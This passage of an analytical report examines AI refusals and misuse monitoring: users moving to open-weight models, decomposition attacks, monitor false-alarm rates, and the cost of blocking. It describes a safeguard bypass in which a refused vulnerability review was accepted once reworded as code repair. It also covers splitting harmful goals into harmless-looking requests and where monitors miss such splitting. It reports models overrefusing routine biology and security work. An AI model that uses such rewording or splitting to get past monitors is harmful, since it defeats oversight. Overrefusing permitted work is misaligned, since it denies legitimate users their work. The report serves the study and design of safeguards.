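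The 19% is a relative difference. *Chinese AI Can Learn to Love the West* (Uren, 2026) gives the underlying rates as 70% for the US contractor and 59% for the Chinese one. With 190 apps for each customer, the gap of 11 percentage points has a 95% interval of roughly 1 to 21 points, so it is probably real, but its size is very uncertain. Uren also points out that even the better rate is poor. A company that shipped this code without checking it would have a serious problem whichever customer it named.

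Hirundo has a commercial interest, because it sells the process that it says removes the bias, but others have found bias too. In Booz Allen's *What's in America's Code*, three of four Chinese models wrote more vulnerable code when the user appeared to work for the US government, while the American model, Claude Opus 4.6, did not. Qwen3-Coder had the largest increase, at 130%, though that figure counts vulnerabilities, not apps that someone could break into. An earlier test, CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), found a similar effect in DeepSeek-R1 when prompts mentioned topics politically sensitive in China.

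None of these tests covered GLM-5.2, and one of Booz Allen's four Chinese models didn't show the effect, so it would be wrong to assume that every Chinese model has it. The tests also don't show that anyone introduced the bias deliberately. Running a model that has the bias on one's own machines doesn't help, because the weakness is in the code it writes. Leaving the customer's name out of the prompt might help, as long as the name isn't in the project's files either.

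Hosted US models don't guarantee secure code either. *AI coding models make working code, not secure code* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports a test of Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and two Gemini models on 200 programming tasks. They produced correct code 83% to 95% of the time, but code that both worked and avoided the flaw in question only 24% to 36% of the time. A security company paid for the study, though it says it had no influence on the design or conclusions. These figures aren't directly comparable with Hirundo's, because Hirundo used a single task and a fairly small model, and tested every app that ran, including some that would have failed a full check of their functions. A fair comparison would give open and hosted models the same tasks and count flaws in the same way. Until someone does that, a programmer who switches should expect to review code from either kind of model, with extra care if the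 model has shown a bias.

Open-weight models differ most clearly from hosted ones in how they are monitored. OpenAI will probably notice and ban someone who uses ChatGPT for an attack, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026), but no provider can see an attacker who runs GLM-5.2 locally. When a legitimate user moves to an open-weight model, the provider loses sight of harmless work, so little useful monitoring is lost at first. However, the user's organization then has to watch for misuse itself, for example by an employee or someone who has stolen an employee's password.

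Departures could also affect the users who stay. Suppose that 10 of a provider's 1,000 security users are attackers. If half of the 990 legitimate users leave and all the attackers remain, the share of attackers rises from 1% to about 2%. A provider that adjusts its filters to the traffic it sees might then have reason to make them stricter, which could drive away more legitimate users. Whether this has happened is unknown, and it wouldn't happen if attackers left at the same rate as legitimate users or faster.

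Moving to another model can reduce data exposure if the user runs the new model on their own hardware, regardless of how much it refuses. Hugging Face's log held credentials that could have caused further damage if leaked, and using a hosted model would have meant sending them to another company. A user who reaches the same open-weight model through a hosting service still sends the data to someone else. Users who run a model privately also have to secure the machine it runs on, which a small organization may do less well than a large provider.

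Sherman (2026), in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, argues that policymakers shouldn't sort models into safe and unsafe by country of origin. He says a ban on Chinese models would have left Hugging Face with only the hosted models it first tried. That slightly overstates the constraint, because a ban would still have allowed American open-weight models, though probably less capable ones. His main point holds, since the same Chinese model could be sensible for reading a confidential log on a private server but risky for writing a defense contractor's software.

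### Whether refusals explain the growth of open models

After the incident, AsiaOne reported fears that US safeguards would push customers toward Chinese rivals. By then, GLM-5.2 had climbed quickly in the usage rankings of OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models. The article also gives a simpler reason for GLM-5.2's popularity, which is that it nearly matches the leading US models in programming and costs less. Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software* likewise says that price draws American developers to Chinese models.

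How companies use open models also suggests that refusals are not the main reason users switch. Luria writes that Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads from Hugging Face over the past year and lists several US products that use them. Airbnb's customer service runs on Alibaba's Qwen, and the legal software company Harvey built a model on Moonshot's Kimi. Conversations about holiday rentals would rarely trigger a filter against biological weapons. These companies may simply want a cheap model they can adapt to their own work. Downloads are also a poor measure of use, because a model downloaded once may never be run or may serve millions of customers.

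The timing makes it even harder to isolate the effect of refusals. Anthropic released Fable 5, with its unusually broad filters, on June 9, 2026, and Z.ai released GLM-5.2 a week later. US export controls imposed that month also made Fable 5 unavailable for a time. A developer who started using GLM-5.2 that summer might have been avoiding the filters, replacing a model that had become unavailable, or trying a cheap new one, and total usage figures would not distinguish between these reasons.

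A better test would follow the same users before and after a safeguard change that affected only some of them, while the model and its price stayed the same. Suppose a provider tightens its biology filter. Researchers would use earlier activity to identify people who do a lot of biology and a comparison group the filter almost never affects, such as historians. They would then measure the share of each group's requests that went to other companies' models in the weeks before and after the change. If the biologists' share rose from 10% to 18% and the historians' from 10% to 14%, the estimated effect of the filter would be 8 − 4 = 4 percentage points. Subtracting the historians' increase accounts for everything that affected both groups, such as a rival's price cut.

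The calculation works only if the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount. Researchers could check whether the groups had changed by similar amounts in earlier months, but a rival's new biology model released in the same week would still distort the result. They should count requests rather than canceled accounts, because a biologist may keep a subscription for everything except biology. They should also keep counting long enough to include people who leave only after repeated refusals.

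Anthropic later loosened Fable 5's biology filters, which allows the same test in reverse. If biologists came back faster than other users, that would be good evidence that the filters had driven them away. If few came back, the result would be harder to interpret, because someone who has set up a new model, adapted their prompts and shown colleagues how to use it may stay there even after their reason for leaving has gone.

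A provider could get cleaner evidence by introducing the next change gradually, starting with randomly chosen accounts. Its logs would show whether those accounts used the model less, but not where the work went. OpenRouter could see its customers' requests move from one model to another, but not work that moves to a private server. In such data, Hugging Face's switch would have appeared only as a sudden fall in requests during the busiest week of its year. Researchers would therefore also have to ask the users whose activity dropped what they had done instead.

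## Telling ordinary task-splitting from decomposition attacks

After a refusal, some users stay with the provider and get their work done by splitting it into smaller requests. To the provider, this can look like a decomposition attack, in which someone pursues a harmful goal through requests that each look harmless. Attackers have completed harmful tasks this way, so providers have good reason to watch for these attacks.

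*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) formally defines a decomposition attack as a series of requests that together achieve a user's harmful goal, although none does so alone. If the goal is legitimate, such as Patro's port of salmon, the rest of the definition describes ordinary prompt splitting. The number, size and order of the requests can be identical in both cases. Wanting to get past a filter doesn't distinguish an attacker either, because a programmer who has received a false refusal wants that too.

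Checking requests one at a time can't reliably distinguish ordinary task-splitting from a decomposition attack. Linder and colleagues, who want models to judge cybersecurity requests by their technical content, acknowledge that their method can miss a sequence in which each request contributes little. A human or AI reviewer therefore needs other evidence, such as the combined result of the requests, an earlier refusal, links to other sessions or accounts, or the user's verified identity.

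### Where the pieces lead

The combined result of a user's requests is the most direct evidence of their goal. A dozen requests about reading sequencing files and counting transcripts add up to an RNA-sequencing program like salmon. Dual-use work is harder to judge, because a tool that finds weak passwords on a network doesn't show whether its user owns the network.

Access to the whole conversation helps a monitor catch harmful tasks that have been split up. Pramod and colleagues built transcripts of an AI agent carrying out split tasks, including 582 harmful and 583 harmless ones. When limited to flagging at most 10% of the harmless tasks, a monitor given only the agent's current message caught 78.4% of the harmful ones, while a monitor given everything up to that point caught 95.6%.

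The monitors were much worse at recognizing when a task became harmful. Pramod and colleagues marked the period from the agent's first harmful step until it achieved the goal. Monitors that judged the agent's actions raised their first alarm within this period in only 33% to 50% of harmful tasks, and most of the badly timed alarms came too early. Of the 21 early alarms the researchers inspected, many concerned preparatory steps that caused no direct harm, and one came before anything harmful had appeared. Ordinary scoring counts an early alarm on an attacker as a success, but an innocent user whose work starts with the same preparation could trigger the same alarm.

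False alarms also depend heavily on the kind of work. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a small classifier that reads the internal activations of Reflection AI's model Beam and carries information forward through a session. The researchers set its threshold to flag about 5% of harmless sessions in a validation set. In the main test, it caught 93.1% of harmful passages and flagged 5.44% of harmless sessions. It flagged 0.56% of 3,217 ordinary coding sessions, but 5.73% of 750 harmless security requests. Security workers also meet more refusals than most programmers, so the users with the most reason to split a task may also face the most false alarms.

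A stricter threshold reduced the rates to 0.09% for ordinary coding and 2.00% for security requests. The classifier then caught 67.6% of harmful security requests, down from 78.7%.

Even these rates may be too low for ambiguous work. An AI judge labeled the test passages, and when its reasoning led to conflicting answers, Alfano and colleagues left the passage unlabeled and out of the score. One passage labeled harmful comes from an invented session in which a user tells an agent to overwrite billing data during a routine "offboarding". An employee retiring an old system might give a very similar instruction.

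To judge the combined result, a provider has to examine the whole conversation, including the parts unrelated to the suspicion. Pramod and colleagues call a monitor "a surveillance mechanism over user interactions". The intrusion is fairly small when a classifier scores text the model is already processing, but much greater when a flag leads an employee to read a week of someone's work.

### Whether a refusal came first

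A refusal just before a series of smaller requests suggests that the user is splitting the task to get around it, but doesn't show whether the refusal was right. How much the refusal should count against the user depends on how often the safeguard refuses each kind of request.

Suppose a safeguard refuses 90% of harmful requests and 5% of harmless ones. A refusal then multiplies the odds that the request was harmful by 18 (0.90 ÷ 0.05). If the rates are 98% and 40%, a refusal multiplies the odds by only about 2.5. In LatchBio's test of biology agents, most systems refused routine tasks more often than tasks with a concealed hazard, so a refusal in that setting would be slight evidence that the user was innocent.

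Monitors may not make this adjustment. Pramod and colleagues also tested conversations in which the model refused the harmful request, so the agent never carried it out. Monitors that judged the agent's actions still flagged 28% to 48% of these conversations with most of the AI models tested. A monitor that read the whole conversation usually gave the refusal message a suspicion score of at least 8 out of 10. These users had asked for something harmful, so the figures don't measure false alarms on innocent users. But if a model wrongly refuses a harmless request, a monitor that treats refusals as a sign of danger could easily repeat the mistake by flagging the conversation.

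The signal also misses attackers who never trigger a refusal. To use it, the provider has to store blocked requests and link them to what the user did next. Some of those requests will be about health or personal trouble, and the user may have dropped them because the refusal felt like an accusation.

### Links across sessions and accounts

A monitor that covers only one conversation misses what the user asks in another. Isak and Dressman (2026), in *Magnet*, propose keeping a record for each account instead. Experts first list the components that various kinds of harm require. After each session, a language model marks which of these components the AI's answers supplied. The system adds them to the account's record and flags the account once the record covers a large enough share of any list.

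In a test of 336 account histories, this method caught 75.0% of attacks, compared with 44.6% for a monitor that judged each session separately. The published scores work out to about 6 false alarms (3.6%) among 168 histories without a successful attack. Those 168 included failed attack attempts as well as real ChatGPT conversations, so the rate for ordinary users could be lower.

The record only grows, which could be a problem for people with varied work. The components listed for phishing include a login form, an email template and hosting instructions. A freelance web developer might collect all of these for different clients within a few months. The method also detects only combinations that an expert has listed in advance. Isak and Dressman assume that each attacker uses a single account. They suggest following someone across accounts by linking payment details, devices or internet addresses,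 but that would also connect accounts that an innocent person keeps separate, such as one for work and one for questions about an illness.

*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that looks for related activity without first establishing who owns each account. It groups similar requests from different users, and when a group collects enough moderately suspicious requests, a language model examines them together. In one test with 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one, the system caught 65.8% of attack campaigns while refusing something in 1.47% of harmless conversations. A standard monitor caught 55% at the same false-alarm rate. When both were set to catch 85.0% of campaigns, the new system interrupted 4.30% of harmless conversations and the standard monitor interrupted 9.01%.

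This is a real improvement, but 1.47% of the 27,200 harmless conversations in such a test is still about 400. The advantage also shrank as the share of harmless traffic grew, and attacks probably make up far fewer than 1 in 100 conversations on a large service. The harmless traffic came from coding and web agents, so the rate for security workers could be higher.

Comparing users can also make one person's suspicious request count against someone else. In an earlier version of the system, ambiguous examples stayed in a group's memory too long and caused many false alarms. Brown and colleagues reduced these false alarms by removing duplicates and selecting the most suspicious examples. A class of students working on the same security exercise could still look like a coordinated campaign. Everyone also loses some privacy, because the system has to compare each new request with other people's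 conversations.

### Verified identity

Work that looks suspicious can make sense once a provider has verified who is doing it. For example, a hospital's security team might send a series of requests about malicious files. Linder and colleagues suggest several levels of access, requiring anything from basic registration to a bank-style identity check, with fewer restrictions at the higher levels.

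Identity is still weak evidence of purpose. An employee can misuse an approved account or have it stolen, and a student or independent researcher may have a good reason for the work but no institution to confirm it. Verification also attaches a name and often an employer to conversations that might otherwise be fairly anonymous, so a leak would do more damage. Verification is most useful for clearing users a monitor has already flagged. Treating every unverified user as suspect would affect far more people.

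### How many innocent users a detector flags

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when attackers are rare. Suppose a provider has 1,000,000 accounts, 100 of which belong to attackers, and its detector catches 95% of the attackers and flags 1% of everyone else. Then suppose overrefusal leads 10% of innocent users to split their tasks, and the detector flags 5% of those users instead of 1%. All of these numbers are assumed.

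| | Before the extra splitting | After the extra splitting |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers flagged | 95 | 95 |
| Innocent accounts flagged | about 10,000 | about 14,000 |
| Share of flags that are right | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| Flagged accounts per attacker caught | 106 | 148 |

The provider catches no more attackers but flags about 4,000 more innocent people. Users who split their tasks make up a tenth of innocent accounts but more than a third of false alarms. By the same arithmetic, a provider that reduced overrefusal could have fewer false alarms without changing its detector.

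No study has measured how often refusals lead people to split tasks, or how often detectors flag them for it, so we don't know how closely this resembles a real service. The assumed jump from 1% to 5% is plausible, given that Alfano and colleagues found a tenfold difference between ordinary coding sessions and security requests.

The assumed 1% could easily be too low, because published rates are usually per session or conversation, and an account can have many. If each session had an independent 0.56% chance of a false alarm, a programmer with 50 sessions would have about a 24% chance of at least one. The real figure would probably be lower, because false alarms are likely to cluster, as refusals do.

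For half of the flags in the example to be right, the detector could flag only about one in 10,500 innocent accounts. A provider can get closer to half by adding a second check. If that check keeps 90% of the flagged attackers and clears 99% of the flagged innocent users, about 86 attackers and 140 innocent users remain, so 38% of the remaining flags are right. This works only if the two checks make different mistakes. A second model that also treats splitting as a sign of an attack would clear far fewer of the innocent users who split their work. Until someone has built a second check that works this well, a flag is a poor reason to close an account, though it does justify investigating further.

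### The Amazon report on Fable 5

In June 2026 the US government had to decide how dangerous one workaround was before anyone had established its scope. Within days of Fable 5's release on June 9, researchers at Amazon had found a way past one of its safeguards. Katie Moussouris, founder of the security company Luta Security, read their paper after Anthropic sent it to her. In her company's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she says that Fable 5 refused to review vulnerable code for security problems but accepted the work when the researchers presented it as ordinary code repair. She says they then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts that test whether the repairs work.

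An attacker or a frustrated programmer could respond to a refusal by rewording the request and continuing in several further steps. Moussouris considers the result routine defensive work, because defenders have to find flaws, fix them and test the fixes every day. The exploit code in Anthropic's account may have been part of this work, since a script that tests a fix sometimes has to trigger the flaw.

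On June 12 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to block foreign nationals, wherever they were, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes this as the first use of export controls to limit access to an AI model.

Officials had good reason to worry. Anthropic itself rates the model behind Fable 5 and Mythos 5 above all but the most skilled human experts at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Only safeguards kept those abilities from the public, and researchers got past one within days. According to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*, the administration reasoned that if US researchers could do this, foreign adversaries could too. Officials quoted in Fox Business' *Trump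 admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* believed the workaround gave access to the model's full cyber abilities. If they were right, even a short delay could have been dangerous. Anthropic, which knew the model best, also had a commercial interest in playing down the problem.

The two sides also disagree about how Anthropic responded. Rozenshtein reports that David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said the company refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that officials gave no details in their first call and asked the company to withdraw Fable 5 within 90 minutes. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export-control bureau, later testified that the government based the order on its own evaluation of the risks. S&P Global (2026) reports that Kessler would neither confirm nor deny that Amazon's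 chief executive had raised concerns with the White House beforehand.

Evidence from the next two weeks suggests the problem was much smaller than officials feared. In Anthropic's tests, many weaker models, such as GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, found the same flaws. All eight models it tested on the exploit, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but Moussouris reached a similar conclusion from the paper. The government lifted the controls on June 30. Anthropic also says CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

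The shutdown also hurt defenders. In *US Limits on Anthropic Fable AI Could Hurt Cybersecurity*, Stokel-Walker (2026) mentions that Mozilla had used an earlier Mythos model to find 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox. Stokel-Walker warns that sudden withdrawals could push defenders toward weaker tools, Chinese models or workarounds that are harder to monitor.

The classifier that Anthropic added before Fable 5 returned blocks the reported technique almost every time, but it also flags more harmless coding requests. Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, which in Anthropic's tests could find the same vulnerabilities. The classifier therefore barely hinders an attacker who only repeats the reported technique. Its value depends on whether it stops people from developing the technique into something worse. Anthropic doesn't estimate how well it does that, or how many more false alarms it causes.

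Moussouris had predicted that any attempt to remove the behavior would make the model less useful for defense, and after the redeployment still complained about "trigger-happy guardrails that shoot down defenders". Some programmers blocked by the new classifier will probably split their work into smaller requests, so any monitor for decomposition attacks could flag more innocent people.

### Scoring the severity of a bypass

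The AI industry had no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak was, which made the dispute harder to resolve. Anthropic has since proposed four criteria, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The table applies them to the Amazon technique.

| Criterion | Low score | High score | Amazon technique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools can do the same | Even experts work significantly faster | Low in Anthropic's tests |
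| Breadth | Works for narrow targets | Works for many kinds of attack | Disputed |
| Ease of weaponization | Needs skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try | Mixed |
| Discoverability | Requires specialist knowledge | Widely known online | High after the news coverage |

The technique is mixed on the ease criterion because it started with a simple request but needed several manual steps afterward. Kahn (2026) reports that Moussouris found the bypass easy but thought Fable's value to defenders outweighed the risk of attackers using it. Getting past the filter took little effort, but the criterion concerns only the attack, and turning the result into a real attack might have taken much more.

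Capability gain is the most useful criterion for separating a harmless workaround from a serious bypass. The other criteria can mislead if a reviewer adds up the scores. Suppose each criterion is scored from 1 to 5. A harmless rewording that everyone knows might score 1 for capability gain, 1 for breadth, 5 for ease and 5 for discoverability, for a total of 12. A dangerous bypass that only a few experts could find and use might score 5, 4, 1 and 1, for a total of 11. Multiplying the scores also ranks the harmless workaround higher, at 25 to 20. Anthropic's proposal doesn't specify how to combine them. Reviewers could sensibly ask first whether the bypass gives attackers anything significant that they couldn't already get, and use ease and discoverability only to decide how quickly to respond.

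This rule might have helped in June, but it wouldn't have resolved the disagreement immediately, because Anthropic compared what the technique had already produced with what weaker models could do, while officials were worried about what it might produce next. A direct test would use security tasks that Mythos 5 can solve and Opus 4.8 can't. If the technique got Fable 5 to solve them, it would be a serious bypass. If Fable 5 still failed after a reasonable number of attempts, the technique would probably be harmless, at least for those kinds of task. The government and Anthropic could prepare these tasks before a model's release to avoid arguing about the test during an emergency.

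One part of a decomposition attack may be a difficult piece of ordinary engineering that the stronger model does much better than weaker ones, though its help looks harmless. If reviewers score that part alone, they will record little or no gain in offensive capability. To measure the gain, they would have to compare the finished attack with what the same person could have achieved using only weaker models.

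## Weighing the cost of a block against the harm it prevents

What attackers could achieve with other tools also matters when a provider decides whether to block a request at all. A block prevents only the harm that wouldn't have happened anyway, and it also stops legitimate users. Whether it is worthwhile depends on four quantities:

- *p* is the chance that a flagged request is harmful.
- *H* is the harm if that request succeeds.
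- *s* is the share of that harm that happens anyway, because the same help is available elsewhere.
- *C* is the average cost of blocking a legitimate request, after the user has adapted.

Blocking pays when

*p* × *H* × (1 − *s*) > (1 − *p*) × *C*

The left side is the harm that an average block prevents, and the right side is its cost to legitimate users. When harmful requests are rare, 1 − *p* is close to 1, so the right side is about *C*.

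*C* depends on what people do after a refusal. The table uses assumed numbers, since no study has measured them.

| What the user does | Share of users | Cost to each | Contribution to *C* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reworks the request and succeeds | 60% | 2 | 1.2 |
| Moves to another tool | 30% | 5 | 1.5 |
| Gives up | 10% | 20 | 2.0 |
| All users | 100% | | 4.7 |

Suppose one flagged request in a million is harmful and *H* is 10 million in the same units. Answering a flagged request then causes 10 units of expected harm. If half of that harm would happen anyway (*s* = 0.5), a block prevents 5 units and costs 4.7, so blocking is barely worthwhile. If *s* is 0.6, a block prevents only 4 units, and the provider should answer. The decision changes at about *s* = 0.53, and nobody can estimate *s* that precisely.

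### How much harm is at stake

Anthropic's case for blocking almost all biology requests at Fable 5's launch rests mainly on a catastrophic *H*, which can make blocking worthwhile even when *p* is tiny. Anthropic also argues that *s* is low, because its tests suggest that the model could give a malicious user capabilities "they could not find anywhere else".

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) gives the closest published estimate of the harm. It considers one route to disaster, in which a lone attacker or very small group engineers a virus. In its scenario, AI enables another 10% of people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering to synthesize a virus as complex as influenza, and also helps with planning an attack. Righetti estimates that, without further safeguards, the annual chance of an epidemic from such an attack would rise from 0.15%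 to 1.0%, causing about 12,000 extra expected deaths a year, or roughly $100 billion in damage. The estimate is very uncertain, with a 90% range of 1,200 to 305,000 for total expected deaths in this scenario.

These are yearly figures for the whole world, whereas *H* concerns a single request. Righetti assumes that an attack that becomes an epidemic would kill about 2.5 million people, a loss of about $20 trillion at the same value per death. But one answer rarely decides whether an attack succeeds, because the attacker still has to do the laboratory work and avoid the police. If answering one harmful request raised the chance of an epidemic by one in two million, *H* would be $10 million, which matches the example if each unit is a dollar. If it raised the chance by one in 20,000, *H* would be $1 billion, and blocking would be worthwhile even if 99% of the harm would happen anyway. Nobody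 has measured which of these two increases is closer to the truth.

A yearly comparison avoids that problem. If safeguards prevented the full $100 billion in damage, they would be worthwhile as long as they caused fewer than about 21 billion false blocks a year at $4.70 each. The low end of Righetti's range is $10 billion. If 90% of that damage would happen even with safeguards, the limit falls to about 210 million false blocks a year, which the whole industry could conceivably exceed.

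Experts expect safeguards to help a lot. Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) surveyed 46 specialists and 22 forecasters with strong track records for *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the median specialist put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%. That estimate rose to 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to synthesize influenza, and fell to 0.4% with countermeasures.

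Filters don't account for that whole reduction, because the countermeasures included both protection against jailbreaks and screening by companies that sell synthetic DNA. The scenario also required the most capable models to have private weights, which removes a blocked attacker's main alternative and so comes close to assuming a low *s*. Views of the underlying risk are still changing. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates of the risk of a large outbreak after seeing a randomized trial of how much language models help people with laboratory work.

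In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) estimate the harm AI adds through cyberattacks by multiplying the number of attacks by the chance of success and the harm per success, then subtracting the harm expected without AI. For a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, they calculate that safeguards would have to cut attackers' effective access to about 1.5% of what an open API gives them to keep the added harm below $1 billion a year. Without that reduction, their figures imply about $67 billion a year in added harm. They chose most of the inputs themselves, and the result scales with an estimate of global cybercrime losses that could be anywhere from $100 billion to $1 trillion.

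Anterola and colleagues consider the evidence on biology too thin for a comparable figure, so they would presumably use Righetti's estimate to organize the debate rather than to set policy. Their cyber threshold compares harm with a legal benchmark rather than with *C*, so a provider could meet it by blocking far more legitimate work than the inequality would justify.

### False alarms that buy no protection

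However large *H* is, it justifies a safeguard's false alarms only if the safeguard also blocks something harmful. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) tested an instruction that primes a model to refuse. The instruction blocked nothing harmful, but it raised false refusals on 100 harmless prompts from 8% to 39%.

The filter in *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) did much better. It reduced the share of harmful prompts that a model answered from 73.2% to 2.4%, but raised the share of safe prompts refused from 1.2% to 10.8%. With the example's values for *H* and *C*, and *s* at 0.5, this filter would be worth using if more than about one in eight million incoming prompts were harmful. The real threshold could be lower, because the safe prompts came from XSTest and were written to look dangerous. It could also be higher, because attackers' requests are better disguised than most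 test prompts.

An average value of *p* can also make a filter look better than it is. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* reports that overcautious models mostly refused harmless questions right next to dangerous areas of knowledge. If so, *p* probably falls as a provider widens its safety margin. Suppose two in a million requests are harmful in the inner half of the margin, nearest the danger, and 0.2 in a million in the outer half. With *s* at 0.5, blocking prevents harm of 10 per request in the inner half and 1 in the outer half. The average of 5.5 exceeds the cost of 4.7, so blocking the whole margin seems worthwhile. But the provider should answer everything in the outer half, where the cost of a block exceeds the harm it prevents.

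### Time and money lost

No one appears to have published an estimate of the hours or money users lose to refusals, but people in the affected fields have described the loss. LatchBio quotes the bioengineer Patrick Boyle, who wrote of using leading models in May 2026 that "my daily experience is one of frustration". In *The safety penalty*, an opinion piece for the security company Cisco Talos, Bianco (2026) argues that every refusal forces an analyst back to working by hand, and that this matters most during an attack.

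The computing cost is probably a small part of *C*. *False Floors* (2026) assumes that sending a refused request to another model costs about a tenth of the normal price for the input text. That leaves out the price of the new answer, but a few minutes of a specialist's time would usually cost more than either the input or the answer.

If an hour of work is worth $60, the costs of $2, $5 and $20 in the example correspond to two, five and twenty minutes of work. Twenty minutes may be about right for someone who gives up on a minor question, but it is far too low for someone who abandons a project. If the 10% who give up lose $500 each, *C* rises from $4.70 to $52.70, and blocking costs more than the harm it prevents at every value of *s* in the example. An estimate based on the typical refusal could therefore miss most of the cost. A provider could improve the estimate by asking a random sample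 of blocked users a week later whether they finished the work and how much longer it took.

### Whether attackers can get the same help elsewhere

Critics of broad safeguards often argue that *s* is already high. Bianco points out that attackers don't need to jailbreak a hosted model when they can download an open-weight one such as GLM-5.2. In his view, defenders increasingly put up with refusals without getting a more capable model in return. If an open-weight model can do the whole task, a determined attacker loses little from the block, and *s* is close to 1.

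The reply is that *s* falls when the blocked model is far ahead of the alternatives. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* finds that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro perform about as well on cyber tasks as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap was six to ten months through most of 2025. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind.

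So a block on a new capability may prevent a lot of harm at first and much less after about half a year. In the example, if *s* is 0.1 when the model comes out, a block prevents harm of 9, about twice its cost. If *s* has risen to 0.8 six months later, the same block prevents only 2. Defenders can use the delay to fix weaknesses, but the provider would need to redo this calculation regularly and drop any block whose cost exceeds the harm it prevents. The provider would have to repeat the process for a new model with new abilities.

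An average lag is a poor guide to any one task. A year ago, open-weight models could already do some of the things a leading model can do now, but they still can't do others. Linder and colleagues' framework for cybersecurity requests offers a rough way to tell these tasks apart, based on how much expertise the answer demonstrates. They argue that a response requiring little expertise may add nothing to what an internet search provides.

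Experts rated two nearly identical requests to make software run automatically at startup, one on Windows and the other on a Cisco Meraki network device. They rated the Windows request common among legitimate users, technically easy and low in risk, and the Meraki request uncommon, difficult and riskier. A filter that treats the two alike would therefore get at least one of them wrong. But such ratings are partly subjective, and the experts disagreed about how much skill it takes to extract data from one Windows file.

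Providers could test *s* directly by giving the blocked tasks to the best open-weight models. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends comparing new open-weight models with existing tools in this way but notes that most evaluations still don't do this systematically.

Even when an alternative exists, not every attacker will use it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) predicts that many users will lack the skill or motivation to remove an open-weight model's safeguards, and identifies highly motivated attackers as the main concern. Righetti similarly expects AI to be least useful to people who could already make a dangerous virus. That weakens the part of Anthropic's argument that refers to state weapons programs, since states often already have the expertise. A biology filter is probably most effective against novices, as long as they can't easily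 find an unfiltered model through a hosting service.

The value of *s* also depends on other companies' decisions. If two companies offer equally capable models and only one blocks a task, attackers can use the other, so blocking it alone achieves little. If both block it, *s* falls to whatever open-weight models allow. Anterola and colleagues similarly argue that one company's safety measures work less well when its competitors don't adopt comparable ones. A high *s* is therefore a better argument against acting alone than against a common rule, unless open-weight models can already do the task.

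Alternatives help legitimate users too, so *s* and *C* are linked. Suppose there were no other tool, and the 30% who would have switched gave up instead. *C* would rise to 1.2 + 0.4 × 20 = 9.2, while *s* would fall to 0 and each block would prevent harm of 10, so blocking would do slightly more good than harm. With an alternative that makes *s* 0.6, *C* is only 4.7, but each block prevents harm of only 4. Critics can't consistently assume that attackers will switch easily and defenders won't, unless they can explain the difference. Sometimes they can, since an attacker may have weeks to set up a private model, while few defenders could do what Hugging Face did and switch in the middle of an incident.

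### Costs outside the formula

The formula treats each block separately, but LatchBio argues that refusals also reduce biologists' trust in AI for productive research. When someone stops using a tool for that reason, the formula leaves out the loss because no block occurs.

A block can also end the provider's ability to monitor an attacker. Suppose monitoring an attacker on a hosted service would prevent a fifth of the harm, and a blocked attacker moves to a private model that nobody monitors. The block then prevents *p* × *H* × (0.8 − *s*), or 3 in the example with *s* at 0.5, which is less than it costs. Losing the ability to monitor the attacker would matter less if the provider could report them, using the blocked attempt as evidence.

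Attackers may also learn to get past the block on the hosted model. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) describes this problem in academic publishing, where sophisticated people may adapt to a control while ordinary users are still harmed by its mistakes. If a fifth of blocked attackers succeed by rewording, the harm prevented in the example falls from 5 to 4, which is enough to reverse the decision. A provider that measured the filter only at launch would miss this change.

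The average also doesn't show how the burden is distributed among users. If 1,000 users together receive 1,000 false blocks a year and ten biologists receive half of them, then at 4.7 per block, each biologist loses 235 a year and everyone else loses about 2.4 on average. The formula would give the same total if the blocks were spread evenly. In practice, the burden falls heavily on people in a few professions, such as biologists and network defenders.

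Access programs may shift the burden of false blocks without removing it. In *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a user complains that such a program could favor researchers at selected institutions over ordinary academics in Brazil and elsewhere. People outside the program would still bear the full burden of each false block, and they may also have the least money to pay for an alternative.

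## Partial answers and explanations in place of flat refusals

A flat refusal leaves the user to guess what went wrong. A provider that withholds the full answer could instead give a reason, suggest a related task or supply the harmless part of the answer. If that helps blocked users finish their work sooner, it lowers *C*, the average cost of blocking a legitimate request.

### What users prefer

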